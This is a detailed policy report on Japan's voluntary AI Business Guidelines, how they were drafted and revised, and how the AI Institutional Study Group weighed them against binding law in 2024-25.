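# Japan's AI Business Guidelines and the study group that weighed voluntary rules against law

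## Why Japan governed AI by guidelines

The AI Business Guidelines are a voluntary code of conduct for organisations in Japan that develop, provide or use AI in their work. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued them on 19 April 2024, with the official English title "AI Guidelines for Business". They have no legal force. Three months later the government set up the AI Institutional Study Group to consider Japan's rules for AI. From August 2024 to February 2025 the group took the Guidelines as its starting point and considered whether they needed to be backed by law. By then Japan had relied on voluntary codes for AI for seven years, and its reasons for doing so shaped what the study group had to decide.

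### Soft law, hard law and goals

Rules without legal force, such as guidelines and technical standards, are called soft law. Hard law has legal force, though it need not carry penalties. Japanese officials usually discuss the choice between soft and hard law together with the choice between rule-based regulation, which prescribes conduct in detail, and goal-based regulation, which sets the result and leaves the method open. *Governance Innovation* (METI, 2020), the first of three reports on regulating digital technology, gives the example of household appliances. The state once specified the size, shape and materials of each appliance. It now specifies only the performance that safety requires, and manufacturers can show that they meet this requirement by following the private sector's industrial standards.

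The appliance rule is still legally binding, and a manufacturer that misses its safety goal breaks the law. Goal-based rules can be binding or voluntary, so the reasons for preferring them don't by themselves justify voluntary guidelines.

Co-regulation lies between direct regulation by the state and self-regulation by industry. The law sets the basic duties, and government and industry work out the details together. The European Union regulates some risky products this way. Its legislation states general requirements, and harmonised standards give manufacturers a way to meet them. The Cabinet Office's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (May 2024), a paper on the options for AI rules, cites this example.

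### Agile governance

The Guidelines are based on agile governance, a doctrine METI set out in its three reports of July 2020, July 2021 and August 2022. The panel behind the reports, led by the University of Tokyo economist Noriyuki Yanagawa, began with what it saw as the flaws of ordinary regulation. Under such regulation, the state writes detailed duties for each industry, inspectors check on companies every year or quarter, and regulators or courts punish violations. The panel counted more than 240 Japanese laws of this kind. In its view, they work where technology changes slowly, people make the decisions and business stays inside national borders.

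Software that learns from data is hard to regulate by law because legislators cannot tell in advance where the risks will lie, inspectors cannot see inside the program, and it may be impossible to establish whose negligence caused an accident. Yanagawa added in the preface to the 2020 report that revising a law takes time in Japan, possibly because of "a strong mindset of making and revising laws without committing any mistakes".

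As a remedy, METI (2021) proposed that governments, businesses, communities and individuals should keep analysing their situation, set goals, design systems to reach them, and improve those systems based on the results. These systems include technology, organisations and rules, such as an encryption method, a complaints department or a statute.

Consumer credit shows how the cycle would work. Japanese law used to cap card companies' lending with a uniform formula based on criteria such as income and household size. Card companies may now use AI to estimate what a customer can pay, as long as the method does not threaten unjust discrimination. A company using the agile approach would first analyse conditions and risks, such as how far it can trust its customer data. It would then set goals, such as limiting bad debts and avoiding unjust discrimination, and design a scoring model, staff oversight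 and a complaints process to meet them. Next, it would run the system and disclose enough for outsiders to judge it. Finally, it would evaluate the results and return to the design if it had missed its goals.

So far this is the plan-do-check-act routine of ordinary quality management. METI (2022) added an outer loop, in which the company keeps checking whether outside conditions, including the law, have changed and whether its goals still make sense. For example, a recession might change which loans count as safe, or public opinion might shift on what counts as unfair.

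In this scheme, companies help write the rules because they hold most of the information, while the government brings the parties together and designs incentives. This depends on companies being candid, which is an obvious worry. Volkswagen, one of the panel's own examples of failed inspection, used software to disguise its cars' emissions during tests for about six years before anyone found out. The case is a good argument against relying on periodic tests, but it also gives little reason to trust a company's account of itself. METI responded by matching the checking to the risk, with options from a self-check to an external audit.

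The panel also admitted that laws that only set goals have drawbacks. Companies may not know what the law forbids, those without expertise may struggle to explain their conduct, and some will do too much while others do too little. The panel wanted non-binding guidelines to address these problems. In the 2020 design, the guidelines suggested ways to reach goals set by law. When METI turned to AI, it kept the guidelines but left out the general law.

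### The judgment of 2021 and the reasons for it

METI published that choice on 15 January 2021 in *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0*, an interim report by a 14-member expert group. The group replaced the law in the 2020 design with non-binding AI principles, and placed a voluntary guideline beneath them to help companies act on them. It judged binding "horizontal" requirements, meaning rules for AI across all sectors, "unnecessary at the moment". Carmaking and health care would stay with their own regulators. If lawmakers returned to the question of a general law, the group wanted them to weigh AI's benefits as well as its risks, and to regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself.

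This view was not unusual at the time. No government had yet adopted a binding horizontal law on AI, and 14 EU member states had recently argued for soft law. But the group's evidence was lopsided. It relied on comments that companies and industry associations had sent to the European Commission. Many of these favoured soft law and none welcomed binding rules for all AI, as one would expect from businesses that would have to obey them. No consumer organisation had a seat in the group. On the consumer side, the group had surveys, including one by the European consumer organisation BEUC in which 43% of consumers felt they did not get enough information about AI, and a handbook from Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency on using AI well.

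The group recognized that companies might have too little incentive to use a guideline that nobody could enforce. To encourage them, it suggested publicity, and perhaps extra points in government procurement for suppliers that respected the AI principles. It thought a survey might be enough to find out whether companies used the guideline at all.

Officials were still defending soft law in May 2024, giving three reasons in the Cabinet Office paper. First, Japan is counting on AI to help with its ageing population and shrinking workforce. Second, AI changes faster than laws can be written and brought into force. Third, rules that spell out detailed duties may deter innovation.

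These reasons support guidelines over law less strongly than they seem to. The second and third are arguments against detailed law more than against law in general. A short statute that set basic duties and left the rest to guidelines would largely avoid those objections, and the officials suggested that kind of co-regulation for developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. Even the first reason can support regulation, since rules might make people more confident about using AI and so speed up its adoption. The paper includes that argument, but also cites the cost of compliance and the difficulty of enforcing rules online against developers, in Japan or abroad, who ignore them.

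Ichikawa (2025), in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, offers a more cultural explanation. The Japanese public worries less than Western publics about future AI threatening humanity, so there has been little demand for strict precautionary rules, which are also hard to enact in the Japanese legal system. Voluntary codes may work better in Japan than elsewhere because most businesses there accept such norms from the government as a matter of course. Ichikawa acknowledges that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies and that malicious actors will not comply with them.

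Japan's criminal code and data protection act apply whether or not AI is involved, and self-driving cars and higher-risk medical devices need official approval under their own statutes. But Japan had no binding law specifically for large or high-risk AI systems.

### From three guidelines to one

Japan's work on AI principles began in April 2016, when it proposed at a meeting of G7 information and communications ministers in Takamatsu that countries work towards principles for AI development. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) credits the meeting with starting the discussions at the G7 and the OECD that preceded the OECD's recommendation on AI in May 2019 and the G20 AI Principles a month later.

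Three sets of domestic guidelines followed. MIC published its AI R&D Guidelines for developers in 2017 and its AI Utilization Guidelines for those who use AI in 2019. Both listed principles and explained what to watch for under each. The government adopted its own list, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, in March 2019. METI published the third set, *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022), in January of that year, carrying out the plan of the 2021 expert group. It covered company management, which in that plan meant raising staff's understanding of AI, setting up a risk management process, and monitoring systems once they were running.

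A company that both built and used AI thus had three documents from two ministries to consult, all written before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In May 2023 the government set up the AI Strategy Council, an expert body led by Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo. On 26 May the council published its *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, which listed dangers including leaks of confidential information, more sophisticated crime and cyberattacks, disinformation and infringement of intellectual property. The summary called for clearer rules as "guardrails" so that the development and use of AI could go ahead, but it kept the emphasis on voluntary effort and did not call for a general AI law. In June, according to CSIS, the council instructed MIC and METI to merge the existing guidelines and update them for generative AI.

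The ministries spent ten months on the guidelines. METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024) reports that each worked through its own expert body and that they invited public comments on a draft from 20 January to 19 February 2024. According to MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン案 概要* (2024), a slide outline of the draft, MIC's two earlier guidelines contributed to the principles, and METI's were the basis for the part on governance, which includes the agile cycle.

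The drafters also drew on the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI systems, including generative AI. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed it at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, while Japan held the G7 presidency. In December 2023 the G7 leaders endorsed the results, which included voluntary guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a "Friends Group" in support, and MIC and METI had written the principles into the Guidelines, where they apply to businesses that deal with advanced AI.

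### Who sat above whom

Critics doubted the voluntary approach before the Guidelines were finished. Some argued that self-discipline would not reduce the risks enough, and others that healthy competition called for proper regulation. In November 2023 officials began studying how to ensure that companies followed codes of conduct such as the Guidelines. In February 2024 a team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill with notification and reporting duties for advanced AI. At the start of August, Kishida said that discussions, "including whether laws will be required or not, have just started", as quoted in Japan Up Close's *What Potential New Regulations Mean for Japan’s AI Strategy* (2024).

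Those discussions took place in the study group, which worked under the AI Strategy Council, a body that gave the government expert advice. Above both was the Council for Integrated Innovation Strategy, a cabinet-level council. It decided the Social Principles, according to the OECD policy database entry *AI Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1*.

The AI Strategy Council asked for the voluntary code, received the finished Guidelines from MIC and METI, and was the parent body of the panel that reviewed them. The staff probably overlapped too. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI strategy across the government, relies on short-term transfers of officials, and CSIS notes that most come from MIC and METI.

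## How the AI Business Guidelines work

The Guidelines consist of a main text of about 40 pages, which sets out aims and principles, and an appendix of more than 180 pages on how to apply them. MIC and METI have revised both several times since April 2024 but have kept the same structure.

### Who is covered

MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025), the main text of version 1.1, covers everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in the course of business, including government bodies and local authorities. It excludes people who use AI privately or are only affected by it, such as a job applicant whose form an AI system scores. The ministries call these people "non-business users" and ask nothing of them, but do ask companies to inform and protect them. The guidelines also exclude those who supply data, and make whoever receives the data responsible for handling it.

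Developers build AI models and the systems around them. Providers put those systems into applications, products or business processes and offer them to others. Business users apply them in their own work, within the limits the provider intended. The roles depend on what a company does, so one company can hold two or three of them.

The boundaries between the roles are unclear in practice, and the ministries tried to clarify them in 2026. According to their slides on the changes, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, is a developer's task. A company that fine-tunes a model and then sells a service built on it is both developer and provider. Connecting a model to documents that it uses when answering is the provider's task.

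### The ten principles

The main text has ten "common guiding principles" for all three roles. Companies are to carry out the first seven themselves and pursue the last three together with the rest of society.

| Principle | What it asks for in practice |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | Respect human rights, do not manipulate people's decisions or emotions, and guard against disinformation and over-reliance on AI |
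| Safety | Analyse risks, keep the system under human control, prepare for failures, and use accurate and lawful training data |
| Fairness | Look for bias in data, models, prompts and connected services, and consider where a person should step in |
| Privacy protection | Follow data protection law and publish a privacy policy |
| Security | Take precautions that are reasonable given current technology, and follow new methods of attack |
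| Transparency | Keep logs, and tell those concerned that AI is in use and what its limits are |
| Accountability | Make data and decisions traceable, name a responsible person, divide responsibility by contract, and keep documents |
| Education and literacy | Train staff, and help others understand AI |
| Fair competition | Help to keep competition around AI fair |
| Innovation | Work with outside partners and make systems compatible with those of others |

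The wording of the principles varies in strength. Companies "should" avoid violating human rights or endangering life, body and property. The ministries say only that most of the other items in the first seven principles are "important", and that companies are "expected" to follow the last three. They also qualify many of the requests. For example, they ask a company to give information "to a reasonable extent" and allow it to protect its trade secrets. The principle on fair competition is a single sentence with no tasks under it.

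These qualifications let both a carmaker and a small shop use the guidelines, but also make it hard to show that anyone has violated them.

### Extra items for advanced AI

The ministries added twelve items from the Hiroshima AI Process for the most advanced systems, including the latest foundation models, which are large general models that other products build on. Developers should test these systems before release, for instance with "red teams" that act as attackers, and watch for misuse afterwards. They should publish what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their governance policies, and protect the systems against hackers and insiders. Where technically possible, they should mark AI-generated content so people can recognise it. They should also protect personal data and intellectual property. Three more items cover research on risks, work on global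 problems such as climate and health, and technical standards.

Providers and business users follow these eleven items as far as they fit their role. The twelfth, on promoting responsible use, applies to them in full.

Developers of advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, which is more detailed. For example, it encourages them to consider rewarding people who report flaws. Since February 2025, developers have been able to assess and report their own compliance through a voluntary framework that the G7 set up with the OECD.

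Version 1.2 addresses this section to a wider audience. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), an overview of that version, says every business involved with AI should act in line with the Hiroshima principles for "all AI actors". But the principles still concern advanced systems and apply only as far as appropriate, so the change probably means little for a company that runs an ordinary chatbot.

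### How a company decides how much to do

The ministries recommend a risk-based approach, in which a company estimates in advance how serious and how likely the harm from a particular use of AI could be, and chooses its precautions accordingly. It may also take its limited resources into account. The ministries do not ask a company to do everything in the Guidelines for every tool it uses, which no company could do. They warn against taking too many precautions as well as too few, since excessive ones can keep a company from benefiting from AI.

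The ministries' draft handbook, *AI事業者ガイドライン活用の手引き（案）* (2026), describes a simple way to match checks to risk. A risk assessment unit reviews high-risk uses, works out precautions and must approve each use. The department concerned checks all other uses itself. The company decides which uses are high-risk. The ministries set no list of their own, although in version 1.2 they added the European Union's list of high-risk systems as reference material.

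The weakest point of the design is that the company that wants to use a tool also judges how dangerous it is. The ministries suggest outside evaluation but do not require it. Two employers could therefore rate the same hiring tool differently without departing from the Guidelines.

The governance section places these decisions inside the agile cycle. After analysing the risks, a company decides whether to develop, provide or use the system. If it goes ahead, it sets a goal, usually in the form of an AI policy. The ministries make senior managers responsible and urge them to treat the effort as an investment.

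The handbook lists four first steps for companies new to AI governance: find out which AI tools the organisation uses and for what, set up a place to ask about risks and another to report incidents, and write rules and teach them to staff.

### The appendix

The appendix gives goals, advice and examples for each part of the main text. According to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）別添（付属資料）概要* (2026), it includes a classification of risks, technical methods for each role, notes on contracts, and accounts of how the city of Kobe and ten companies, including Fujitsu, SoftBank and Amazon Web Services, govern their AI. These accounts are useful models for a large business, but they come from organisations that already had AI governance practices to present.

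The general checklist in the original version of MIC's *チェックリスト* (2024) has nine questions, such as whether the company respects privacy and follows the relevant laws. A company could tick all nine in a few minutes without changing anything. The accompanying worksheet is more demanding. The company names who fills it in, who checks that the work has been done and who is responsible, then writes down its specific approach to each item with a date for review. It may delete items that do not apply.

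### A hiring tool, from developer to employer

One of the ministries' worked examples is an AI tool that screens job applications. The development department of a fictional Company A trains a model on past application forms and recruiters' decisions on them. Other departments turn the model into a service, and recruiters across the group consult its output when they screen new forms. In MIC's *主体横断的な仮想事例* (2024), the detailed version of the case, the recruiter makes the final decision on each applicant.

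One corporate group holds all three roles here, so everyone has a reason to cooperate. The arrangement is easier to test if three separate companies hold them.

The developer of a hiring tool should obtain the training data lawfully, check that they are representative and look for unfair bias in the finished system. If recruiters used to favour men, a model trained on their decisions may do the same. The ministries warn that deleting the applicant's sex from the forms may not help, because the model can infer it from other details. The developer should also document how it collected and labelled the data and which algorithms it used, as far as possible in a form that a third party could verify, though it need not publish all of this. It should tell the provider what the tool is for, what could foreseeably go wrong, where bias may remain and that accuracy may change once the tool is in use.

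**The provider** should keep to the uses the developer intended and check whether the employer's circumstances differ from those the developer assumed. For example, a tool trained on forms from new graduates might do badly with experienced engineers. The provider should regularly examine the tool's results and the grounds for them, and ask the developer to reassess the model if necessary. It should also give the employer terms of service, a privacy policy, and plain information on the tool's proper uses, risks, faults and updates.

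**The employer** should follow the provider's instructions and take care with the personal information it enters. Because the tool helps evaluate people, the employer should also tell applicants that it uses AI, have a person make a reasoned judgement, and explain the result to applicants who ask. The ministries know that people tend to trust a machine's answer. One remedy they mention is for the person approving a result to work out their own reasons first.

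If the developer tells nobody about the bias in its data, the provider may still find the problem, since it is supposed to monitor the results, but perhaps only after the employer has unfairly rejected many applicants. If the provider fails to pass on a warning about experienced engineers, the employer may misuse the tool in good faith. Applicants receive an explanation only if they request one, so if the employer never mentions AI, they will not know to ask and will lose most of their protection.

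None of the three would face a penalty under the Guidelines. If there are consequences, they come from somewhere else.

### What gives the Guidelines force

The clearest way to make a recommendation binding is to write it into a contract, since a company that breaks the contract can face a claim. The provider could require the developer to disclose known biases, and the employer could require regular checks. The appendix has advice on such contracts for ready-made, customised and newly built systems, and METI also has a checklist for AI contracts. According to the handbook, some companies use the Guidelines when they negotiate contracts, but there is less evidence on which clauses they agree. A small employer that buys a standard service may have to accept the seller's terms.

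Reputation is the sanction the ministries themselves mention. They warn companies that they may lose business if society finds their efforts inadequate, but the main text gives no case of this happening. The handbook has some evidence that the Guidelines can help a company's reputation, since companies reported that referring to them made a good impression on outsiders. But a company can get that benefit by mentioning the Guidelines without following them closely.

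Public procurement, an incentive that the expert group of 2021 suggested, could give businesses a stronger reason to follow the AI Business Guidelines. In version 1.2, the ministries refer to the Digital Agency's guideline on how government should buy and use generative AI, but that reference does not make following the AI Business Guidelines a condition of winning a contract. This report therefore only assumes that procurement puts pressure on businesses to follow them.

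Existing law applies whether or not a company accepts the Guidelines. An employer that mishandles applicants' data may break the data protection act, and the Guidelines are partly a reminder of such duties. The ministries also advise companies to consider, when deciding which logs to keep, that the logs may matter as evidence in a claim for damages. A court could plausibly use the Guidelines to judge how much care a company should have taken, but the handbook cites no ruling to support this.

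Lawyers already advise their clients to take the Guidelines seriously. In an August 2026 newsletter on Japan's AI law, One Asia Lawyers Group calls it a mistake to think that companies need do nothing because the AI Promotion Act has no penalties. The firm considers the Guidelines and the government's newer appropriateness guideline a practical code of conduct that fills the gaps in the Act. Such advice doesn't show what companies actually do.

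### Drafting and revision

MIC and METI consulted their expert bodies, held discussions with companies, and sought the views of about 100 people, including company representatives, researchers and consumer groups, according to their *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0”* (2024). The public consultation received 3,947 comments.

The ministries call the Guidelines a "living document", which they keep updating. A METI official's slides of July 2025 mention revisions about once or twice a year, without a fixed schedule. The expert bodies have continued to meet. According to MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026), a summary of the year's work, an MIC panel on AI governance now does most of the ministry's share of the work, and a parent body approves the important decisions. METI's group works alongside them, and the consultancy PwC supports both ministries as a contractor.

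Version 1.01 of the guidelines, MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.01版）* (22 November 2024), updated the references. It added footnotes on the study group, official copyright guidance, and a safety evaluation guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body set up in February 2024.

Version 1.1, of 28 March 2025, changed the principles themselves. The ministries added advice on keeping pirated and other illegal material out of training data, on human review of generative AI output, and on over-reliance on automated judgements. They also tightened a sentence on transparency. In version 1.01, informing others did not involve disclosing algorithms or source code. In version 1.1, it does not "necessarily" involve this, and companies still have to meet requests for explanation and accountability, which makes it slightly harder to cite trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information.

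Version 1.2 of the guidelines, dated 31 March 2026, deals with AI agents and robots. The ministries define an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a particular goal. "Physical AI" takes in information through sensors, decides what to do and acts on the physical world, for example by moving or handling objects.

AI agents may do things nobody intended, and they give attackers more ways in. An agent connected to a company's databases might send confidential data outside the company. The ministries therefore recommend giving agents only the permissions and data they need, restricting the tools they can connect to, and building in points where a person decides. Business users should regularly check the record of what an agent has done. Developers should not rely on a language model's explanation of its own decision, because the explanation is plausible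 but does not show how the model reached the decision. The ministries also warn about personal data left on robots' hardware.

Most of this advice is in the appendix. Members of METI's expert group wanted more at their meeting on 5 March 2026, according to METI's minutes, *第九回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026). One comment was that the main text asked only for security measures reasonable for the technology of the time, and could mention specific ones such as sandboxing (running a system in an isolated environment). Others proposed fail-safe design for robots and basic principles for dividing responsibility between agents and people. The ministries' overview of version 1.2 still has the general wording on security.

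The ministries also put off most of the work on "agentic AI", a term MIC uses for several agents working together. They planned to note only that it could increase the risks, and to add a definition and more detail in a later year. Version 1.2 was still the latest in August 2026. Agile governance is supposed to let rules keep pace with technology. A yearly revision that leaves out a known problem falls short of that aim, though it is probably faster than amending a law.

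### How many companies follow them

Each revision has also made the Guidelines longer. Experts advising the ministries worried about local governments and small businesses that were only starting to manage AI. In December 2025, MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025), a discussion paper for version 1.2, included obstacles to using the Guidelines among its topics. The handbook was one response, and MIC also planned a chatbot to help companies find the passages they need.

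MIC has surveyed businesses about the Guidelines, and the handbook draws on the replies and on separate interviews. Companies reported using the Guidelines to write internal policies, identify risks and prepare training. Some said the Guidelines gave departments and business partners a common vocabulary. These answers came from companies already using the Guidelines, so they show that the text is useful to some businesses but not how many Japanese companies know of it or follow it.

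## How the study group weighed voluntary rules against law

### The options on the table

Two proposals for regulating the developers of the largest AI models were circulating before the study group first met. The stricter one came in February 2024 from five volunteers in a working group of the Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team. Two of the volunteers, the lawyer Keiji Tonomura and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, later sat on the study group. A third, the lawyer Atsushi Okada, sat on the AI Strategy Council.

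In *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024) proposed that the government designate developers of foundation models above a certain size or with certain purposes. A designated developer would have seven duties, adapted from promises that large American developers had made in 2023:

- test models in high-risk areas, using its own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and governments
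- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what its models can and cannot do
- support research on risks to society

Industry would write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute, and officials could demand corrections and inspect a company that broke the rules or had an incident. Fines or criminal penalties would help enforce these requirements, though the amounts were left open.

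They gave two scenarios to show why Japan needed such a law. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the other, a Western model causes trouble, and its developer first answers the American and European authorities, which have legal powers, while Japan waits for details.

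The project team itself was more cautious. In the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (April 2024), it made voluntary action the basis and wanted only the minimum necessary hard law. According to the AI Strategy Council's minutes (2024), officials presented their own paper to the council on 22 May. This Cabinet Office paper sorted AI businesses by role and risk.

| | High impact and risk | Low impact and risk |
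|---|---|---|
| Developers | Consider whether a law should supplement the Guidelines, with details left to a public-private body | Guidelines; avoid regulation |
| Providers and business users | Existing laws for each industry, such as those on cars and medical devices | Guidelines |

Developers of large, general-purpose models were the difficult case and the candidates for co-regulation. Officials doubted that a model's size reliably measured its risk and suggested also considering its uses. Separately, they raised the possibility of improvement orders or public naming for AI that criminals were likely to misuse.

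Prime Minister Kishida narrowed the choice when he opened the debate on 2 August 2024. He set four principles: balance risk and innovation, keep the rules flexible, make them work with international ones, and have the government buy and use AI properly. Under the first, he told members to start from guidelines and match precautions to the level of risk, according to the AI Strategy Council and study group's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). A law remained possible, and Jiji Press (2024) described the group as considering legal regulation of generative AI developers, but supporters of a law would have to show why it was needed in addition to the Guidelines.

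### Fifteen hearings in three weeks

The study group met seven times and heard witnesses at three of those meetings, on 23 August, 10 September and 12 September 2024. Its Interim Report (*中間とりまとめ*, 4 February 2025) lists 15 witnesses. Nine were companies. The others were two professors, a lawyer, a research network, a standards committee and the city of Kobe, which had passed an ordinance on AI in March 2024.

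The group of 14 included a consumer adviser, which was an improvement on the expert group of 2021. But no consumer organisation or representative of artists and other rights holders was among the witnesses. On 10 September a member suggested that the group look next at how the public and other countries viewed the matter. Two days later the group heard from Google, Microsoft, Meta, a professor, NTT and the banking group SMFG. It held no more hearings, and next met on 26 December to discuss a finished draft.

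The group relied on surveys to gauge public opinion. It cited a KPMG study of 17,193 people in 17 countries, about 1,000 in each. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country. About 77% thought AI needed regulation, which put Japan in the middle. These figures show that people were uneasy, but not whether they preferred a law to a guideline, because neither survey question offered that choice. In another survey, of 4,000 people in Japan, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against misuse of AI and crime, which is more a demand to stop fraudsters than to impose duties on developers.

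The group also had some evidence on whether rules would encourage people to use AI. Among 620 people who were unsure about generative AI or did not want to use it, about 22% said they would want to if there were a proper way to monitor and audit its use. A similar share said the same about rules on privacy and data leaks. This supports the argument that regulation can help adoption, but only for a minority of reluctant people. Adoption in Japan was low, with 9.1% of individuals having used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States.

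The most relevant survey for judging voluntary rules, by PwC, found that fewer companies in Japan than in the United States were taking steps to govern AI risks. It dates from 2023, before the Guidelines, so it could not measure their effect. The Interim Report has no figures on how many companies followed the Guidelines.

### The arguments and the replies

In the discussion after the ministers left the first meeting, a member who had explained the Guidelines to foreign companies said they changed the subject when they heard there was no penalty. The minutes do not name this member, who still thought hard law should be used sparingly for now and that the major companies followed soft law anyway. But the member wanted Japan to be able to compel companies to provide information, and wanted certification or subsidies so that conscientious companies would not lose out.

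This is one person's recollection, and a company that changes the subject has not necessarily broken a guideline. Still, it points to a real weakness in relying on reputation and deference to the government, which may work well with a Japanese manufacturer but much less well with a foreign developer that has no office in Tokyo.

By contrast, Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, told the group that a law on the largest models would achieve little, because foreign companies would not hand over information bearing on national security even if Japanese law required it. According to the study group's minutes of 10 September 2024, the company's general view was that customers would reject unethical AI and that the state should legislate only where the market failed to do so. When a member asked what existing law failed to cover, the company could not think of an example.

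The market argument depends on whether customers can see what is wrong. With a biased hiring tool, the customer is the employer, but the people harmed are the applicants. One member accepted that reputation mattered but thought important areas sometimes needed hard law and enforcement of existing statutes.

To address the enforcement problem, Microsoft proposed that developers of very risky models notify the government and that companies running the computing infrastructure need a licence. A cloud provider can measure how much computation a customer uses without looking inside the model, so it could check that the customer had notified the government. Microsoft wanted the threshold set by computation, as in the United States and the EU, but conceded to a questioner that small models were improving and computation might not always be the best measure. The proposal is practical, but Microsoft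 is a very large cloud provider, and a licence would probably be a heavier burden for smaller rivals.

Google preferred to start from existing law. According to the study group's minutes of 12 September 2024, it wanted each industry's regulator to handle AI in its own field, a central body to coordinate them, and new rules only for gaps that the government had identified. This would avoid duplicate rules, but it would work only if regulators enforced the laws they already had. One member raised a similar concern about hiring at the joint meeting of 26 December (*AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2024). The OECD's AI principles, which Japan had helped to write, call for people harmed by an AI decision to be able to get an explanation and challenge it. The member did not believe that Japanese recruiters were following these principles. The minutes contain no data to support this, but it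 was the group's clearest example of a voluntary rule that companies might be ignoring.

Meta, which publishes its Llama models for others to modify, argued that a developer should not be held responsible for harm caused by someone downstream. It also thought that open publication let many people find and fix flaws. Study group members saw the value of open models but worried that exempting them would leave a gap in any law and be unfair to competing developers.

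Smaller developers objected that disclosure was burdensome and of limited use. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, said that publishing the results of red-team tests meant little while everyone tested differently, and that small companies could not match OpenAI's expertise. A member agreed that pointless disclosure was a burden and suggested developing standard test data in Japan. These objections support better standards as much as they support leaving companies alone. The standards committee's witness said that the EU connects its laws to technical standards, while Japan had guidelines but no such link.

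NTT proposed starting with guidelines and later passing laws only against particular practices that had caused documented damage. It argued that preventive rules could go too far and hold back innovation. Asked how the government would find out about harm that nobody had made public, NTT suggested collecting reports from rights holders through a digital platform.

Several members liked the idea of building rules from cases, but one said collecting the cases was the hardest part. Another observed that the group had gathered examples of responsible AI use and should also look for harm from irresponsible users. NTT's approach suits frequent, limited harms such as copyright infringement, because lawmakers can learn from early cases how to handle later ones. It is much less suited to a rare disaster, such as an attack on infrastructure, because the law may need to prevent even the first case.

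### The rule and how to test it

In the Interim Report, the group repeated the usual argument that guidelines offer speed and leave room for innovation. But it admitted that guidelines may depend on companies' goodwill, whereas a law with penalties lets the state compel companies. It also recognised a middle option, a law without penalties, and thought that writing a company's duties into a statute would, even without penalties, have some effect on both Japanese and foreign businesses.

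The study group worried that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation might make them too hesitant to develop AI. JEITA, the electronics industry association, objected in its comments on the draft that much of the generative AI in Japan comes from abroad, so the habits of Japanese companies are a poor basis for deciding how to regulate it.

Under the group's rule, the government should generally respect companies' autonomy and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary effort to deal with the problem. Where an industry already has its own law, officials should use that law first.

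The group set no measure of compliance, no deadline and no procedure for deciding whether voluntary effort had failed. JEITA asked the government to explain, whenever it did regulate, why it could not rely on voluntary effort. An association of financial companies asked for concrete examples of such cases. In the secretariat's summary of the public comments, officials replied to both that they had noted the opinion and expected it to inform future policy.

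The wording allows the government to act before harm occurs, since the standard is what officials can expect of companies rather than what companies have already done. For example, a developer that profits from secrecy has an obvious reason not to disclose a flaw, and officials can conclude this without waiting for an accident. But without an agreed test, companies can keep asking for more time, and officials can refuse it whenever they choose.

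Voluntary rules are also hard to monitor, because the government needs information from companies to know whether they are complying, and the companies can refuse to give it. The group partly addressed this by recommending a legal basis for asking companies to cooperate with government inquiries. That could help officials find out what companies are doing, but they would still need to decide how much non-compliance is too much.

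Members knew the arrangement was provisional. According to the study group's minutes of 26 December 2024, one member said at the fifth meeting that penalties at the first stage would draw everyone into arguing over the details of duties, and that a next step could follow once the system was running. Another warned that AI might look completely different in three years and pose risks the law would not cover.

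### What happened to the duties for large models

The group did not adopt the special duties that Tonomura and his colleagues had proposed for designated developers. In August, a member was still suggesting that model developers report regularly on how they managed risk and notify the government of serious incidents. By 26 December the chair, Yutaka Matsuo, was describing a lighter approach. The government would write a guideline covering risks "including" those of large general-purpose AI, encourage companies to follow it, investigate malicious cases and find out what the main AI companies were doing.

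The group gave only one reason in its report. Other countries regulated models by training computation or number of users, but some newer models performed well without being large, so Japan needed to consider what else to take into account. This is a fair objection to a threshold based on computation alone, but a weaker one to imposing any duties at all, because officials had already suggested in May that Japan could look at a model's use as well as its size.

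President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but this cannot have caused Japan's change, because the Japanese draft had come out on 26 December 2024. The draft's provisional English translation, *Interim Report (Tentative)*, describes Biden's order as still in force and already contains the doubts about size. An outline of the bill that officials prepared in December was also for a law to promote AI, without designated developers.

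Officials may have seen it coming after Trump's election in November, though nobody gave that as a reason in the minutes of the December meetings. Concern about competitiveness is a more likely influence, since a member had warned in August that developers would have little reason to work in Japan if its rules were stricter than America's. But at that time, a reporting duty would only have brought Japan closer to the American rules. Most of the companies that testified also wanted to rely on guidelines and existing law. Several of these things probably mattered, but the published record does not show who decided to drop the duties or when.

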